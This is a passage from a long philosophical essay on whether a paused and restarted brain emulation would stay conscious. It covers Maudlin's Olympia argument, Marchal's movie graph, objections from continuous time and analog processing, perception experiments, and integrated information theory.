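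The case resembles one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised about moral responsibility. Someone implants a device in Jones's brain that will make him commit a crime if he wavers. Jones commits the crime without wavering, so the device stays idle, and Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. One could argue similarly that the clamped network computed its response in the ordinary way, since the clamps did nothing. Whether a functionalist can argue this depends on whether the clamps count as part of the machine.

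### Maudlin's argument

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had made the opposite change, adding alternatives to a machine without altering its activity. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, begins by setting aside objections that rely on strange materials or slow clocks. He considers a computer that goes through one cycle every 1,000 years and spends 999 of them in scattered pieces. He finds it exceedingly odd that such a machine could be conscious, but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. His own argument concerns how little a machine has to do. It aims to show that three claims cannot all be true:

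- *Sufficiency.* Any machine that runs the right program on the right input has a certain experience, say a toothache.
- *Necessity.* Only a system that performs some nontrivial computation can have that experience.
- *Dependence on activity.* Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience during it.

Suppose a clockwork machine called Klara runs the program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full (1) or empty (0). Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that the ones Klara visits on this run stand side by side in the order of the visits. If the machine visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough at the later place and connects the two with a pipe so that they always hold the same value.

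He then builds a replacement, Olympia. At first she is only an arm that moves from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others at fixed places. She makes every change Klara would have made, in the same order. But she would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so she is a replay, and by the necessity claim she has no toothache.

Next, Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and a chain from each float to a copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy still, in the state that Klara would have reached at that step. If a trough held the wrong amount of water when the arm arrived, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, the arm would stop, and that copy of Klara would take over. Olympia would now respond correctly to any input, so she is running the program and, by the sufficiency claim, has a toothache.

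On the actual run, however, every trough holds what it should. No float moves, the chains hang slack, and the copies of Klara stay frozen. The arm does what it did before. By the third claim, attaching the copies cannot have given Olympia a toothache, and the three claims contradict one another.

Maudlin adds two variations to show how small a change could decide whether Olympia has a toothache. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, without touching them. If anything removed the wooden blocks, the gears would jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should vanish. In the second, the chains slowly rust. At some point they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and the toothache should stop, although nothing that happens during a run has changed.

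A computationalist might reply that the physical activity is different because different things would have happened if the input had been different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine from which someone removes pins that the ball never goes near. A ball launched in the same way follows the same path for the same reasons, even though other launches would now turn out differently. He also imagines two recordings of a brain that match impulse for impulse. If a synapse that played no part in either had broken between the two recordings, a computationalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious during the first and not the second.

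The argument could undermine the case for accepting the doctor's offer. As Maudlin points out, the silicon neuron experiment relies on the idea that experience is unlikely to depend on what carries the signals if the pattern of activity stays the same. A computationalist who says that an untouched piece of metal can stop a toothache has little basis for insisting that replacing every neuron with a chip would leave experience unchanged.

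Maudlin concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for consciousness, but he leaves open the possibility that a silicon or even a hydraulic brain could be conscious. He allows that the right computational structure may be necessary, provided that what the system *would* do depends directly on the activity inside it. The doctor's device might well meet that condition.

### Marchal's step eight

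Marchal independently reached a similar contradiction in 1988 but drew the opposite conclusion. His version, the *movie graph argument*, is now the eighth step of his case that physics follows from computation. The seventh step used the universal dovetailer, and a materialist could avoid its conclusion by holding that the physical universe is too small to run such a program for long. The eighth step is meant to show that this reply does not help the materialist.

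In Standish's account of the original argument, a network of artificial neurons in a glass plate communicates by light. A camera films the network during a conscious experience. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film back onto the plate, so that every neuron lights up when it did before. The plate no longer contributes anything, so someone removes it and leaves the film running. The lamp isn't producing any of the film's states either, so someone switches it off. A film moving through a dark projector differs from a motionless film with an observer moving past it only in whether the film or the observer is taken to be at rest. If the experience had survived every stage, it would exist only while somebody moved relative to the film.

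Standish sees an apparent weakness in the argument, which is that the film and the experience are not wholly independent. The film records a physical process that did support the experience, so if the experience had been different, the film would have been different too. According to Standish, Marchal answers this objection by asking what an experience depends on at a particular time and place. Showing the film later doesn't attach the experience to the time and place of the showing, because the experience depends only on the original computation.

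In the later version, Marchal borrows from Maudlin. An engineer can reduce the physical activity behind any one experience as far as desired, even to nothing in the case of a dream without inputs or outputs, and then restore the missing alternatives with inactive parts. If experience depended on physical activity, a full experience could therefore depend on almost none, which Marchal regards as absurd. Maudlin responds to the contradiction by giving up the claim that computation is sufficient for experience, while Marchal keeps that claim and gives up the tie to physical activity. In his view, a pain at a certain place and time belongs to a type of computation rather than to a machine state at that place and time. That type of computation exists in arithmetic whether or not any machine carries it out.

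If all computations exist in arithmetic, infinitely many of them pass through your current state and then continue in different ways. What you should expect to see next depends on how those continuations are weighted, so Marchal concludes that the laws of physics must follow from the weighting. He considers this testable, because predictions calculated from the weights might disagree with what physicists observe.

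In the online discussion after Evgenii Rudnyi's post *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness* (2017), Marchal told David Nyman that Maudlin focuses on counterfactuals, while the movie graph argument starts from the idea that a computation is a logical relation and needs no physical assumptions. Marchal compared materialists who insist on a fundamental physical world to creationists who accept the evidence for evolution but add that God was needed to make it possible.

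The comparison is fair only if the physical world plays no role. On a less extreme view, the physical world determines which computations are carried out, and so which experiences occur. Marchal can deny this only if Olympia's run genuinely carries out the computation, because his argument depends on a full computation with almost no physical activity. If Marchal is right, the patient's pause matters very little, because the later steps exist in arithmetic anyway. The experience would continue even if the device were never restarted, and restarting it would only determine whether the family gets the patient back.

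Standish considers avoiding the contradiction by appealing to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every alternative occurs in some universe, so the copies of Klara are not idle. But a physical reality that large would also contain all possible human experiences, as the seventh step of Marchal's argument requires, so his conclusion about physics would still follow.

### What idle parts contribute

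A matching list of states doesn't show whether each state, with its inputs, actually produced the next, or whether the system would have done something else if its state or input had been different. A system can meet one of these conditions but not the other.

| System | Does each state produce the next? | Would a different state or input have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Device restored after a pause | Yes | Yes |
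| Replay from a recording | No | No |
| Shiller's brain transducer | Only through an outside machine | Yes |
| Olympia's arm alone | No, the arm ignores the troughs | No |
| Olympia with the copies of Klara | No, the arm still ignores them | Yes |
| Neurons under a clamp that never acts | Yes | No |

One way to defend computationalism is to treat the second question as decisive. In *Re*, part of an online exchange with Marchal, Maloney (1999) argued that a computation depends on the machine's entire physical structure, including its inactive parts, so changing those parts changes the program. This kind of dependence is ordinary. Whether a chain would hold if pulled, for example, is a fact about the chain as it is now, and Maudlin agrees that such facts depend on a system's whole physical state. The defender therefore has to reject only the claim that experience depends on activity alone.

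Marchal asked Maloney how an inactive block could be necessary for an experience during a single run. Pointing out that the block is real doesn't answer that question. Campero and colleagues report a related point from the philosopher Colin Klein, that anesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. We wouldn't expect a drug to remove an experience by disabling only neurons that weren't going to fire.

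Not every silent neuron is idle, however. A neuron that stays silent because its input was too weak to make it fire has responded to that input, and its silence affects the neurons after it. Campero and colleagues make a similar observation about artificial networks, in which a value of zero carries information. The frozen copies of Klara are different, because removing them all would not change the run.

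The more promising defense treats the first question as decisive. It uses Klein's *dispositional* account of implementation, on which a system computes when its active parts exercise their dispositions to respond. A machine can then run a program on some inputs even if it lacks the parts it would need for others. On this account, the idle copies of Klara add nothing to Olympia's computation. Olympia does little computing even without them, because the arm never responds to the troughs. The computationalist can therefore say that Olympia has no toothache with or without the copies, which removes the contradiction.

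According to Standish, Klein also objected that Olympia is a special case of an *oracle machine*, a computer that can consult a source of ready-made answers. Olympia's answers come from a computation that someone carried out earlier. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle likewise accuses Maudlin of confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations.

The dispositional account also covers the clamp that never acts. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Likewise, the clamped neurons keep their dispositions to respond to one another, and they exercise them when the light is green. The clamps would interfere only if the light changed. Gidon and colleagues treat neurons and clamps as one machine with a very simple program, and on that description the computation has indeed degenerated. The functionalist has to say that the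 neurons are the relevant system. This seems reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that what the whole apparatus would do under every input determines what it is computing.

### A movie of a brain and a working mechanism

Kanai and Ma (2026) develop a formal version of this defense in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. On their view, if consciousness is computational, it depends on structure that a system has through its own causal organization, regardless of how an observer labels its states. Finding that structure requires considering how the system's internal parts would respond to interventions, as well as the system's output.

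Their illustration is a machine with two internal values, x and y, each 0 or 1, and an input u. At every step

x(t+1) = y(t) and y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is x. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and the input is always 0, the output runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If someone sets y to 0 at the start, the output stays at 0. A player that merely displays a recording of the first run will go on showing 0, 1, 0, 1, and it contains no y that anyone could change. A lookup table can do better and give the right output for every series of inputs, but it too need not contain anything that plays the part of y.

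A movie of a brain fails for the same reason as the recording, since changing one frame has no effect on the next. A computer simulation could succeed if its physical parts really divide into states that respond to interventions as the brain's states would. Kanai and Ma prove that if an aspect of consciousness depends only on this intrinsic organization, any system with the same organization shares it. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is still useful, because anyone who says "it's only a simulation" must then name the missing structure. Kanai and Ma do not claim that today's computers have the required organization.

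Their answer to Maudlin is that the alternatives must belong to parts that help to produce the present state. The register that holds y meets this condition, because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step of the actual run. Olympia's idle copies of Klara do not meet it. Maudlin himself ended with a condition close to this one, so the two sides may disagree more about whether a view with this condition still counts as computationalism than about machines.

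The requirement that parts be active leaves a difficulty at a finer scale. Suppose x and u are never both 1 during a certain run. An engineer could replace the ⊕ gate with an ordinary "or" gate, which gives 1 when either value or both are 1, and every step of the run would be the same. The register for y is active in both machines, so the requirement doesn't settle whether the swap affects experience. Every real chip, and presumably every brain, contains much structure that makes no difference during any given second. Kanai and Ma leave open which division of a system into parts is the right one.

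### What a restart has to restore

A saved state records a single instant. The file that holds it does nothing, and on Kanai and Ma's view it is no more conscious than a stored map of a brain's connections. The patient's experience can resume only if the technicians load the state into a mechanism that follows F. Halting the clock leaves that mechanism in place, but if they move the state to another machine, they must supply the mechanism again with the same program. Kanai and Ma mention pausing and resuming only briefly. They accept that it raises questions about continuity in time, but deny that it shows that the organization is missing.

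Technicians could also cheat by loading the save and then playing a log of an earlier run from it. The patient would finish the interrupted sentence perfectly, but the first unexpected question would expose the trick because the log would contain no answer to it. The doctor can therefore test the ability to respond, though not consciousness itself. A device built like Olympia, with working copies on standby, would pass every such test, so the doctor also needs to know how the device produces its answers.

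Playing recorded *inputs* to the patient, by contrast, changes what reaches the network but not how the network computes. The 2025 paper compares this to making the subject wear green glasses. A restarted patient who watched a recording of yesterday's hospital room would still be working out each response to it.

Suppose the restart restores the brain's state but damages some circuits that the patient won't use for the next hour. On Maloney's view the program has already changed, and perhaps the experience with it, whereas on Klein's view the experience is unaffected until those circuits are needed. The patient can't tell by introspection during that hour which view is right, and afterwards the damage will matter on both views.

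## The objection that consciousness needs continuous physical time

Once the technicians have loaded the saved state into a mechanism that follows F, nothing in computational functionalism gives the patient a reason to worry about the year that has gone by. F counts steps and ignores seconds. Experience may not ignore them, and several neuroscientists and philosophers have argued that it needs "real" or "continuous" time. They can mean four different things by this:

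- *Right speed.* While the process runs, it must run at roughly the pace of a living brain.
- *No gaps.* The process must not stop.
- *No steps.* The process must change smoothly, without jumping from one state to the next.
- *Coupling.* The process must keep interacting with a world that does not wait for it.

Someone who accepts one of these claims doesn't have to accept the others, and they have different consequences for the patient.

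| Claim | Does it forbid a pause? | Does it forbid digital consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Right speed | No | No, though it rules out very slow machines |
| No gaps | Yes, if the pause is longer than the longest permitted gap | Only if the idle part of a clock cycle counts as a gap |
| No steps | No | Yes |
| Coupling | Yes, if the world carries on in the meantime | No, though it may rule out a closed simulation |

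A device that runs as fast as a living brain all day and is paused all night still runs at the right speed whenever it is running. The claim that consciousness requires the right speed is therefore an objection to Shiller's atlas and the clerks with their pencils, but not to pausing the device.

The critic must specify how long a gap has to be to matter. If any interval without change is enough, no clocked chip could be conscious, because each cycle contains such an interval. If gaps shorter than a millisecond are harmless, an ordinary chip meets the requirement, but a simulation paused for a year does not. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so that threshold would not be arbitrary, but it would still need a defense. The critic must also explain how a longer gap would affect consciousness. If the patient merely has no experience during the gap, most functionalists already agree.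 If no experience can span a gap, the patient loses at most the experience in progress when the pause begins, such as hearing a note. The pause would be disastrous only if a process that had stopped could never be conscious again, and living brains that fell silent and recovered provide direct evidence on that question.

The voltages inside a digital chip change continuously, but engineers design the chip so that small variations don't affect its computation. Because every digital computer already changes smoothly as a physical object, someone who objects that a simulation runs in discrete steps must require smooth change specifically in the quantities that the brain's functioning depends on.

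### Seth's argument from time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), points out that only the order of events matters for Turing computation. He develops the point in an essay, Freethink's *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops — but conscious minds don’t*, where the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm fixes the order of its steps and nothing else about time. A million years could pass between two steps and it would still be the same computation.
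2. Brains exist in physical time and cannot step outside it. Their cells have to work constantly to hold off decay, with perhaps a billion chemical reactions per second in each one.
3. Conscious experience is also inseparable from physical time. It has duration and flow as well as succession.
4. So consciousness cannot be a matter of algorithms alone.

Premise 1 is correct, and it is why the proof by induction works for a pause of any length. Premise 3 is much harder to establish. In another essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth writes that experience "does not stutter from one state to another; it flows." Experience does seem that way, but as Mogensen argued, an experience of something continuous need not itself be continuous.

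Even if timing matters to experience, this argument alone does not show that no digital device could be conscious. Seth writes that computation exists out of time but computers do not, and a computer running an algorithm spends a definite time on each step. The doctor can therefore specify the timing along with the algorithm. The argument would then give the patient a reason to insist on a device that runs at the right speed, and perhaps on one that nobody ever stops. To rule out every digital device, Seth needs either the claim about steps or his separate view that consciousness depends on living matter.

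Seth connects the argument to computers' tendency to get stuck in loops. At Madrid airport, an automated jet bridge repeatedly approached his plane and withdrew until a worker intervened. He suggests that animals almost never get stuck like this because they constantly need to keep themselves alive, and that AI based on Turing computation will always be vulnerable to such loops. But the doctor's device copies a particular brain. If the patient would have become bored with a hopeless task and walked away, F takes the device through the same boredom. Seth's point counts against the device only if no program can reproduce what the brain does. That claim is about what computers can calculate, and it does not follow from anything about time.

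### Pausing a continuous machine

Other critics take the fact that a computer can be paused as a sign that it is not conscious. Mind Matters (2024) quotes the psychologist Marc Wittmann, who observes that one could shut down a computer, store it somewhere free of dust, and switch it on a hundred years later to carry on processing data. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025) summarizes a fuller argument from the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano. He holds that digital computers work in discrete, simulated time and that pausing them does not affect the computation. He concludes that they cannot support the continuous dynamics required for consciousness, and in particular for the feeling that time is passing. He leaves open whether artificial systems with continuous dynamics could be conscious.

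It is hard to see why the mere possibility of a pause should matter. A computer that nobody pauses runs just as steadily as one that nobody could pause. If the first computer lacked experience because someone could have paused it, experience would depend on something that never happened, as in the case of the clamp that never acts.

Continuous machines can also stop and resume. Suppose a smoothly changing system has state x and input u and follows the equation

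dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)).

Engineers hold x constant from time T until time T + D, then release it and supply the inputs it would have had, each one D seconds late. If f is well behaved enough for the state and inputs to determine what follows, and y is the state of the interrupted system, then after the release

y(t) = x(t − D).

The system does everything it would have done, but D seconds later. This is the continuous version of the proof for digital devices, and it also works because f does not depend on the date. Electronic analog computers of the mid-twentieth century had a "hold" setting that froze a calculation, with capacitors storing the voltages. The capacitors leaked, so a long hold introduced errors, but that was a limit of the components. A machine might therefore meet Buonomano's condition, which forbids steps, and still have a pause button. Being easy to pause does not distinguish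 digital machines from continuous ones.

According to an essay in The Transmitter, most theories of consciousness seem to assume that consciousness, like music, exists only as it flows through time. Like the comparison with running, this supports the modest claim that there is no experience while the device is idle. It gives less support to the claim that a very slow simulation would lack experience. We could not follow a melody played at one note a year because our memory and attention would keep their usual pace, whereas in a slowed simulation they would slow down along with the rest of the brain.

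### A world that does not wait

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Murray Shanahan contrasts an interruptible language model with a cook boiling a pan. The contrast concerns coupling, since an animal's brain has to keep in step with the physical world. Shanahan notes that even a sleeping person's brain is "a maelstrom of ongoing electrical activity".

The boiling pan example shows why evolution did not produce animals that can pause, but not that pausing would damage an animal's experience. A cook who froze for a minute and then resumed would find a mess on the stove, but so would a cook who had left the room for a minute.

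Shanahan also cautions against concluding that a language model, because it can be interrupted, could experience only the present instant. William James compared that kind of experience to a glow-worm's spark, which lights up the present point and leaves everything else dark. James thought human experience was more like a saddle, from which we look both backward and forward in time. Each word a language model produces depends on the conversation so far, and its whole task is to predict what comes next, so nothing in its design rules out a present that includes some past and future.

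He finds a sharper difference in their inputs. An animal's surroundings usually change little from one moment to the next, so each of its experiences is only slightly different from the one before. A language model receives a series of words, which need not resemble their neighbors. The doctor's patient is like the animal in this respect, because the hospital room changes gradually even if the device registers it in steps.

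Dreams count against a strong version of the coupling claim, since a dreamer can have vivid experiences while taking in little of the bedroom and hardly moving. They don't rule out a weaker version, because the dreaming brain still exchanges signals with the heart, lungs and gut. Salom describes a harder case, in which engineers move the minds of androids into a closed simulation but let their signals keep driving the old robot bodies for a while. Nothing from outside reaches the minds any more, though someone watching the bodies might not realize it. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs the real world has to say that the androids lost consciousness at the moment of transfer, even if their processing continued exactly as before.

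### Deadlines as part of the task

A system can depend on exact timing and still be a computer. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, start with the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, an early games console. The console had no memory set aside for a whole picture, so the program had to draw the maze while the television's electron beam was crossing the screen. In the 63.6 microseconds the beam took over each line, the program had to set up the left half and then change the settings just before the beam reached the right half. This is why the dots that Pac-Man eats, which were round in the arcade, became rectangles on the Atari. Even the right instructions in the right order would have spoiled the game if the program had sent them too early or too late.

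Engineers call this *real-time computing* and distinguish three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline means total failure. After a firm deadline, the result is useless, but the system can survive an occasional miss. After a soft deadline, the result gradually loses value. Ritchie and Klein argue that in such systems correct timing is part of the task itself, and that an account of the computation that omits timing does not explain how the machine succeeds.

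They consider an objection that would make computing timeless again. Perhaps the machine computes a pair (A, T), where A is the answer and T is the time it is due. They reply that calculating that something should happen at T is different from reliably making it happen at T. For example, a brain simulation can take a week to calculate correctly that a neuron fires at 105 milliseconds.

Ritchie and Klein accept that real-time computing is not medium-independent, meaning that it matters what the machine is made of. Different machines can do the same job, but only if their materials let them meet its timing requirements. Their subject is how to explain what computers and brains do, and they don't discuss consciousness. But some theorists say that the brain's dependence on time shows it is not a computer, and Ritchie and Klein answer that it may be a computer that has to meet deadlines.

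Campero and colleagues draw on this proposal when they classify the objection from physical time. In their scheme, a degree 1 objection challenges computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness possible, a degree 2 objection raises serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection implies that digital consciousness is impossible. They put physical time at degree 1. A definition of computation that includes timing is richer than the standard ones, but digital machines can satisfy it, as the Atari did. Campero and colleagues also mention an algorithm whose successive states are laid out along a wall. The states are in the right order, yet the wall does not seem to be doing what a running computer does, so even a functionalist who thinks speed is irrelevant may want the definition to include time in some way.

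This classification seems right for the claims about speed and coupling. It also suggests when a pause would miss a deadline. On Ritchie and Klein's account, a computer's deadlines come from the other systems it works with. A device that controls a living body has many of them, and some are hard, such as the next breath. Stopping it without a ventilator would be fatal for reasons unrelated to consciousness. A closed simulation has no such deadlines because it doesn't work with any outside system.

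A critic could reply that experience has its own time limits, so that the second half of a note must follow the first within, say, half a second. This would repeat the claim about gaps with a specific limit, which the patient's reports could not help us find.

### The analog objection

Of the four claims, only the claim that consciousness cannot proceed in discrete steps would make the doctor's device impossible at any speed and on any schedule. Its defenders usually argue from how neurons work. Seth lists electromagnetic fields, freely spreading chemicals and fine-grained timing among the brain processes that Turing computation may be unable to reproduce exactly. He also cites Piccinini's view that neural computation combines continuous and discrete signals. A spike either happens or doesn't, but it can happen at any moment, and its exact timing seems to carry information in the sense of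 smell. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru likewise attribute the brain's continuous computation to its fluid material, in which ions flow and chemicals diffuse. Fekete analyzes a digital computer simulating a network of neurons and concludes that the two match only partially at best, and that only continuous, open, analog systems could be conscious machines.

Campero and colleagues ask whether analog processing is necessary for consciousness or is just the brain's way of carrying out functions that a digital device could also carry out. They grade the objection at degree 3 because no digital machine could be conscious if analog processing were necessary.

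"Analog" does not always mean "continuous", however. Campero and colleagues report the philosopher Corey Maley's view that a representation is analog if its size varies with the size of what it represents. A column of mercury gets taller as the temperature rises, whereas the digits "20" are no bigger than the digits "19". By this definition, the second hand of a clock is analog even if it jumps once a second. Evidence that the brain is analog in Maley's sense would therefore not show that the brain, or a conscious machine, cannot work in discrete steps.

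An analog brain would raise a different difficulty, because an analog device directly uses the physical properties of its material. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley (2023) makes a related objection to Piccinini's definition of computation, which ignores what the variables are physically made of. A physical mechanism responds to something like a voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, not to an abstract 1. The designers of a chip decide which voltages count as 1, but nobody made that decision for neurons. Maley argues that Piccinini's account must either count too many things as computers or exclude brains. Even a lawn sprinkler follows a rule in Piccinini's broad sense, since water pressure and the position of the nozzle determine where the jet goes.

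If Maley is right, computational functionalists need a better account of what the brain and the device both compute. They could widen "computation" to include analog kinds, but Seth points out that they would then have less reason to expect silicon to be capable of it. That weakens the case for saying yes to the doctor, but it doesn't show that the device would feel nothing.

### Approximating a continuous brain

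The usual reply is that a digital device can approximate a continuous process as closely as necessary. Chaos seems to undermine this reply, because tiny differences grow very quickly in a chaotic system. Suppose a rounding error of one part in 10^16 doubled every 10 milliseconds. After 53 doublings, or about half a second, it would be as large as the signal. Ten more decimal digits of precision would delay this by only a third of a second.

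Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, answer that chaotic systems stay within a characteristic set of states, called an attractor, and that a digital model can depart from the original's exact path while keeping its long-run statistics. Weather models soon get the rain on a particular afternoon wrong, but they can capture how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. A digital brain might likewise capture whatever matters for consciousness.

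The living brain would not follow exactly the same path twice either, because its ion channels open and close partly at random. This noise is vastly larger than one part in 10^16. The doctor only has to match the range of things the patient might have done, so extra decimal places far below the noise would not help.

There may be exceptions. Campero and colleagues cite a proof by Pour-El and Richards that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate, and they say it is not yet known whether brains use anything similar. They also describe an argument by Landgrebe and Smith that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction among brain, body and surroundings, which engineers deliberately suppress in digital computers. Klatzmann and Doerig would ask why chaos should matter to consciousness when it isn't crucial to how hurricanes form. One possible answer, they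 suggest, is that a brain is conscious only in certain regions of its attractor, which researchers could test.

A close approximation would not satisfy a critic who thinks smoothness matters in itself, regardless of its effects. Klatzmann and Doerig say that no experiment could support this view, for the same reason that the patient's report after the operation settles nothing. They are right, but no experiment could refute it either.

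### Is human perception discrete?

If human experience came in separate moments, it would be harder to argue that a conscious process must be continuous. Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch revived this old idea in a 2003 review, *Is perception discrete or continuous?* Much of the argument since then has been about an illusion in which some people watching a turning patterned wheel directly, in steady light, occasionally see it reverse. A turning wheel can also appear to go backward in films, because the camera records separate frames.

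VanRullen, Leila Reddy and Koch measured this illusion in 2005. It was strongest when the pattern repeated about 10 times a second, whatever the spacing of its stripes, and it almost disappeared when people attended to something else. A model in which attention samples movement between 10 and 20 times a second fitted the results. If the brain took 13 samples a second of a pattern that repeated 10 times a second, the pattern would move forward by 10/13 of its spacing between samples, which, as in film, looks the same as moving backward by 3/13.

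Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman had already reported evidence against whole-scene snapshots in 2004. Their observers watched a rotating drum next to its mirror image. If the brain took such snapshots, both should have appeared to reverse together, but nearly all the reversals affected only one at a time. They proposed that detectors for the two directions of movement compete, and that the wrong ones occasionally win after the others have tired. VanRullen and his colleagues can reply that attention samples one object at a time. But then the illusion shows at most that one kind of visual processing is periodic, and gives no reason to think experience as a whole comes in frames.

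Michael Herzog, Thomas Kammer and Frank Scharnowski argued for much longer moments in *Time Slices* (2016). In one experiment they discuss, observers see two short vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar slightly to one side. About 30 milliseconds later, a pair with the opposite offset replaces them. Observers see a single pair, almost perfectly aligned. Yet a magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain can shift what they report toward one offset or the other, even when it comes more than a third of a second after the bars appeared. The brain must still hold separate traces of both pairs then, although observers never see them separately. Herzog and his colleagues concluded that unconscious processing runs almost continuously and in fine detail, while conscious percepts arise at discrete moments that can be up to 400 milliseconds apart.

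This result alone could reflect a smooth process that averages over time. In 2019, Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog tried to distinguish such a process from discrete time windows, using streams of lines that spread outward from the center of a screen. When one line was offset, observers saw the rest of the stream as offset too. When a later line had the opposite offset, the two offsets combined, and observers could not report them individually, even when they were up to 450 milliseconds apart. A sliding average would depend only on the interval between the offsets, but offsets that were close together failed to combine if they fell on opposite sides of a boundary between time windows. The first window began when the stream appeared, and its length varied from person to person.

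In 2018, Fekete and several colleagues had replied to the earlier work that a continuous account could explain the same data, and that networks of neurons could not replace the whole content of perception in discrete updates as quickly as our experience would require. The 2019 experiment is the best evidence so far for discrete windows, but it concerns how people combine the features of briefly flashed lines, and hearing, pain and mood might work differently.

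Even if all conscious perception came in windows, the process that produces it could still be continuous, just as water flows steadily into a dripping tap and leaves in separate drops. In Herzog's own model, nearly continuous processing produces discrete percepts. The experiments therefore can't show that the brain works in steps as a digital computer does. The interval between two percepts also wouldn't resemble a pause, because the brain is preparing the next percept throughout the interval, while a paused device does nothing. Discrete perception would weaken the argument from the flow of experience, but a critic could still hold that the neurons must change smoothly and never stop.

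## The objection that consciousness depends on the physical machine

On several theories of consciousness, a computer could pass through all the states of a brain, at the right speed, and still lack the physical property that makes the brain conscious. Depending on the theory, that property might be the way the brain's parts act on one another, the electromagnetic field around the neurons, or the chemistry that keeps them alive. On any of these theories, the patient has a reason to refuse an ordinary computer. The patient has a reason to fear a pause only if some device could have the property and a pause would damage that property.

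### Wholes and parts in integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. The theory starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as unity, and sets out what a physical system would need in order to have them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate unity with the word "HONEYMOON" on a blank page. Seeing it is a single experience, different from seeing "HONEY" on the left and, separately, "MOON" on the right. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be an irreducible whole, meaning that the system's present state constrains its own past and future in ways that its parts, taken separately, do not. The quantity Φ (phi) measures, roughly, how much of this constraint would disappear if someone cut the system at its weakest point.

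Two tiny machines show how this differs from activity. Each has two units, A and B, which can be on or off. In the crossed machine, each unit copies the other:

A(t+1) = B(t) and B(t+1) = A(t).

In the separate machine, each unit copies itself:

A(t+1) = A(t) and B(t+1) = B(t).

If both units start on, they stay on forever in either machine, so records of the two runs would match. But IIT counts the crossed machine as a whole, because if random noise replaced the signals between its units, A's present state would no longer affect what B does next. The same change would make no difference in the separate machine, because its units exchange no signals. That pair has a Φ of zero, and IIT treats it as two isolated memories.

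IIT also has a rule called exclusion, which says that when systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. Two people in conversation affect each other much less than the parts of each brain affect one another, so they remain two subjects and do not form a third. The rule also applies to scales of size and time. Tononi and Koch think the relevant scale for human consciousness is probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds, not molecules over nanoseconds.

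According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense that we are. But the doctor would have to copy that structure in hardware, and an ordinary computer copies it only in software.

### Why a perfect simulation would fall short

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. Searle made a similar point about hurricanes, but Tononi and Koch add an argument about the computer itself, a physical object whose causal powers belong to its transistors. A typical circuit element receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. They therefore suspect that the computer would break up into a great many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ, operating at the speed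 of the computer's clock. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that they hold this to be true whatever program the computer runs, even a flawless simulation of a human brain.

Findlay, Marshall, Tononi, Koch and others later checked the idea on systems small enough to analyze. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), they compared simple networks with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them exactly. One network has four units and a Φ of 391.25 "ibits", IIT's unit for Φ. The computer that simulates it has 117 units and a Φ of less than 6, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy*. Findlay and colleagues show that the difference does not depend on what the small network computes. They conclude that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate our behavior, and possibly even our neurons, without having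 our experience.

That is a conclusion about what IIT implies, and a functionalist can reject the theory. The functionalist can also point out that a running emulation contains real causes and effects at the scale of the simulated neurons. Changing the memory cells that represent one neuron would soon change the cells that represent its neighbors, which is the kind of dependence that Kanai and Ma look for. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), this larger pattern doesn't count because IIT's exclusion rule assigns consciousness to individual gates instead. So the case against the simulated brain depends heavily on exclusion. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find exclusion a reasonable assumption but consider it arguably the only one of IIT's basic principles that is not obvious from introspection. A patient who doubts exclusion has little reason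 to think that tiny experiences in the gates, if there are any, would prevent a larger one.

### Silent parts and locked parts

On most theories, a neuron contributes to experience by firing. On integrated information theory (IIT), a neuron that could fire but doesn't also contributes, because its silence makes some past and future states of the brain more likely than others. Tononi and Koch predict that a nearly silent cortex could still support an experience, perhaps like the awareness without content that some meditators seek. If a drug disabled the same neurons, they would be just as silent but contribute nothing. Defenders of IIT can therefore reject Maudlin's claim that two systems engaged in the same activity must have the same experience.

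A paused device is silent in the way that drugged neurons are. The patient's state in the middle of a sentence would not stay the same if the parts of the device were free to respond to one another. To keep it, technicians have to lock every part in place, and the rule during the pause becomes

s(t+1) = s(t).

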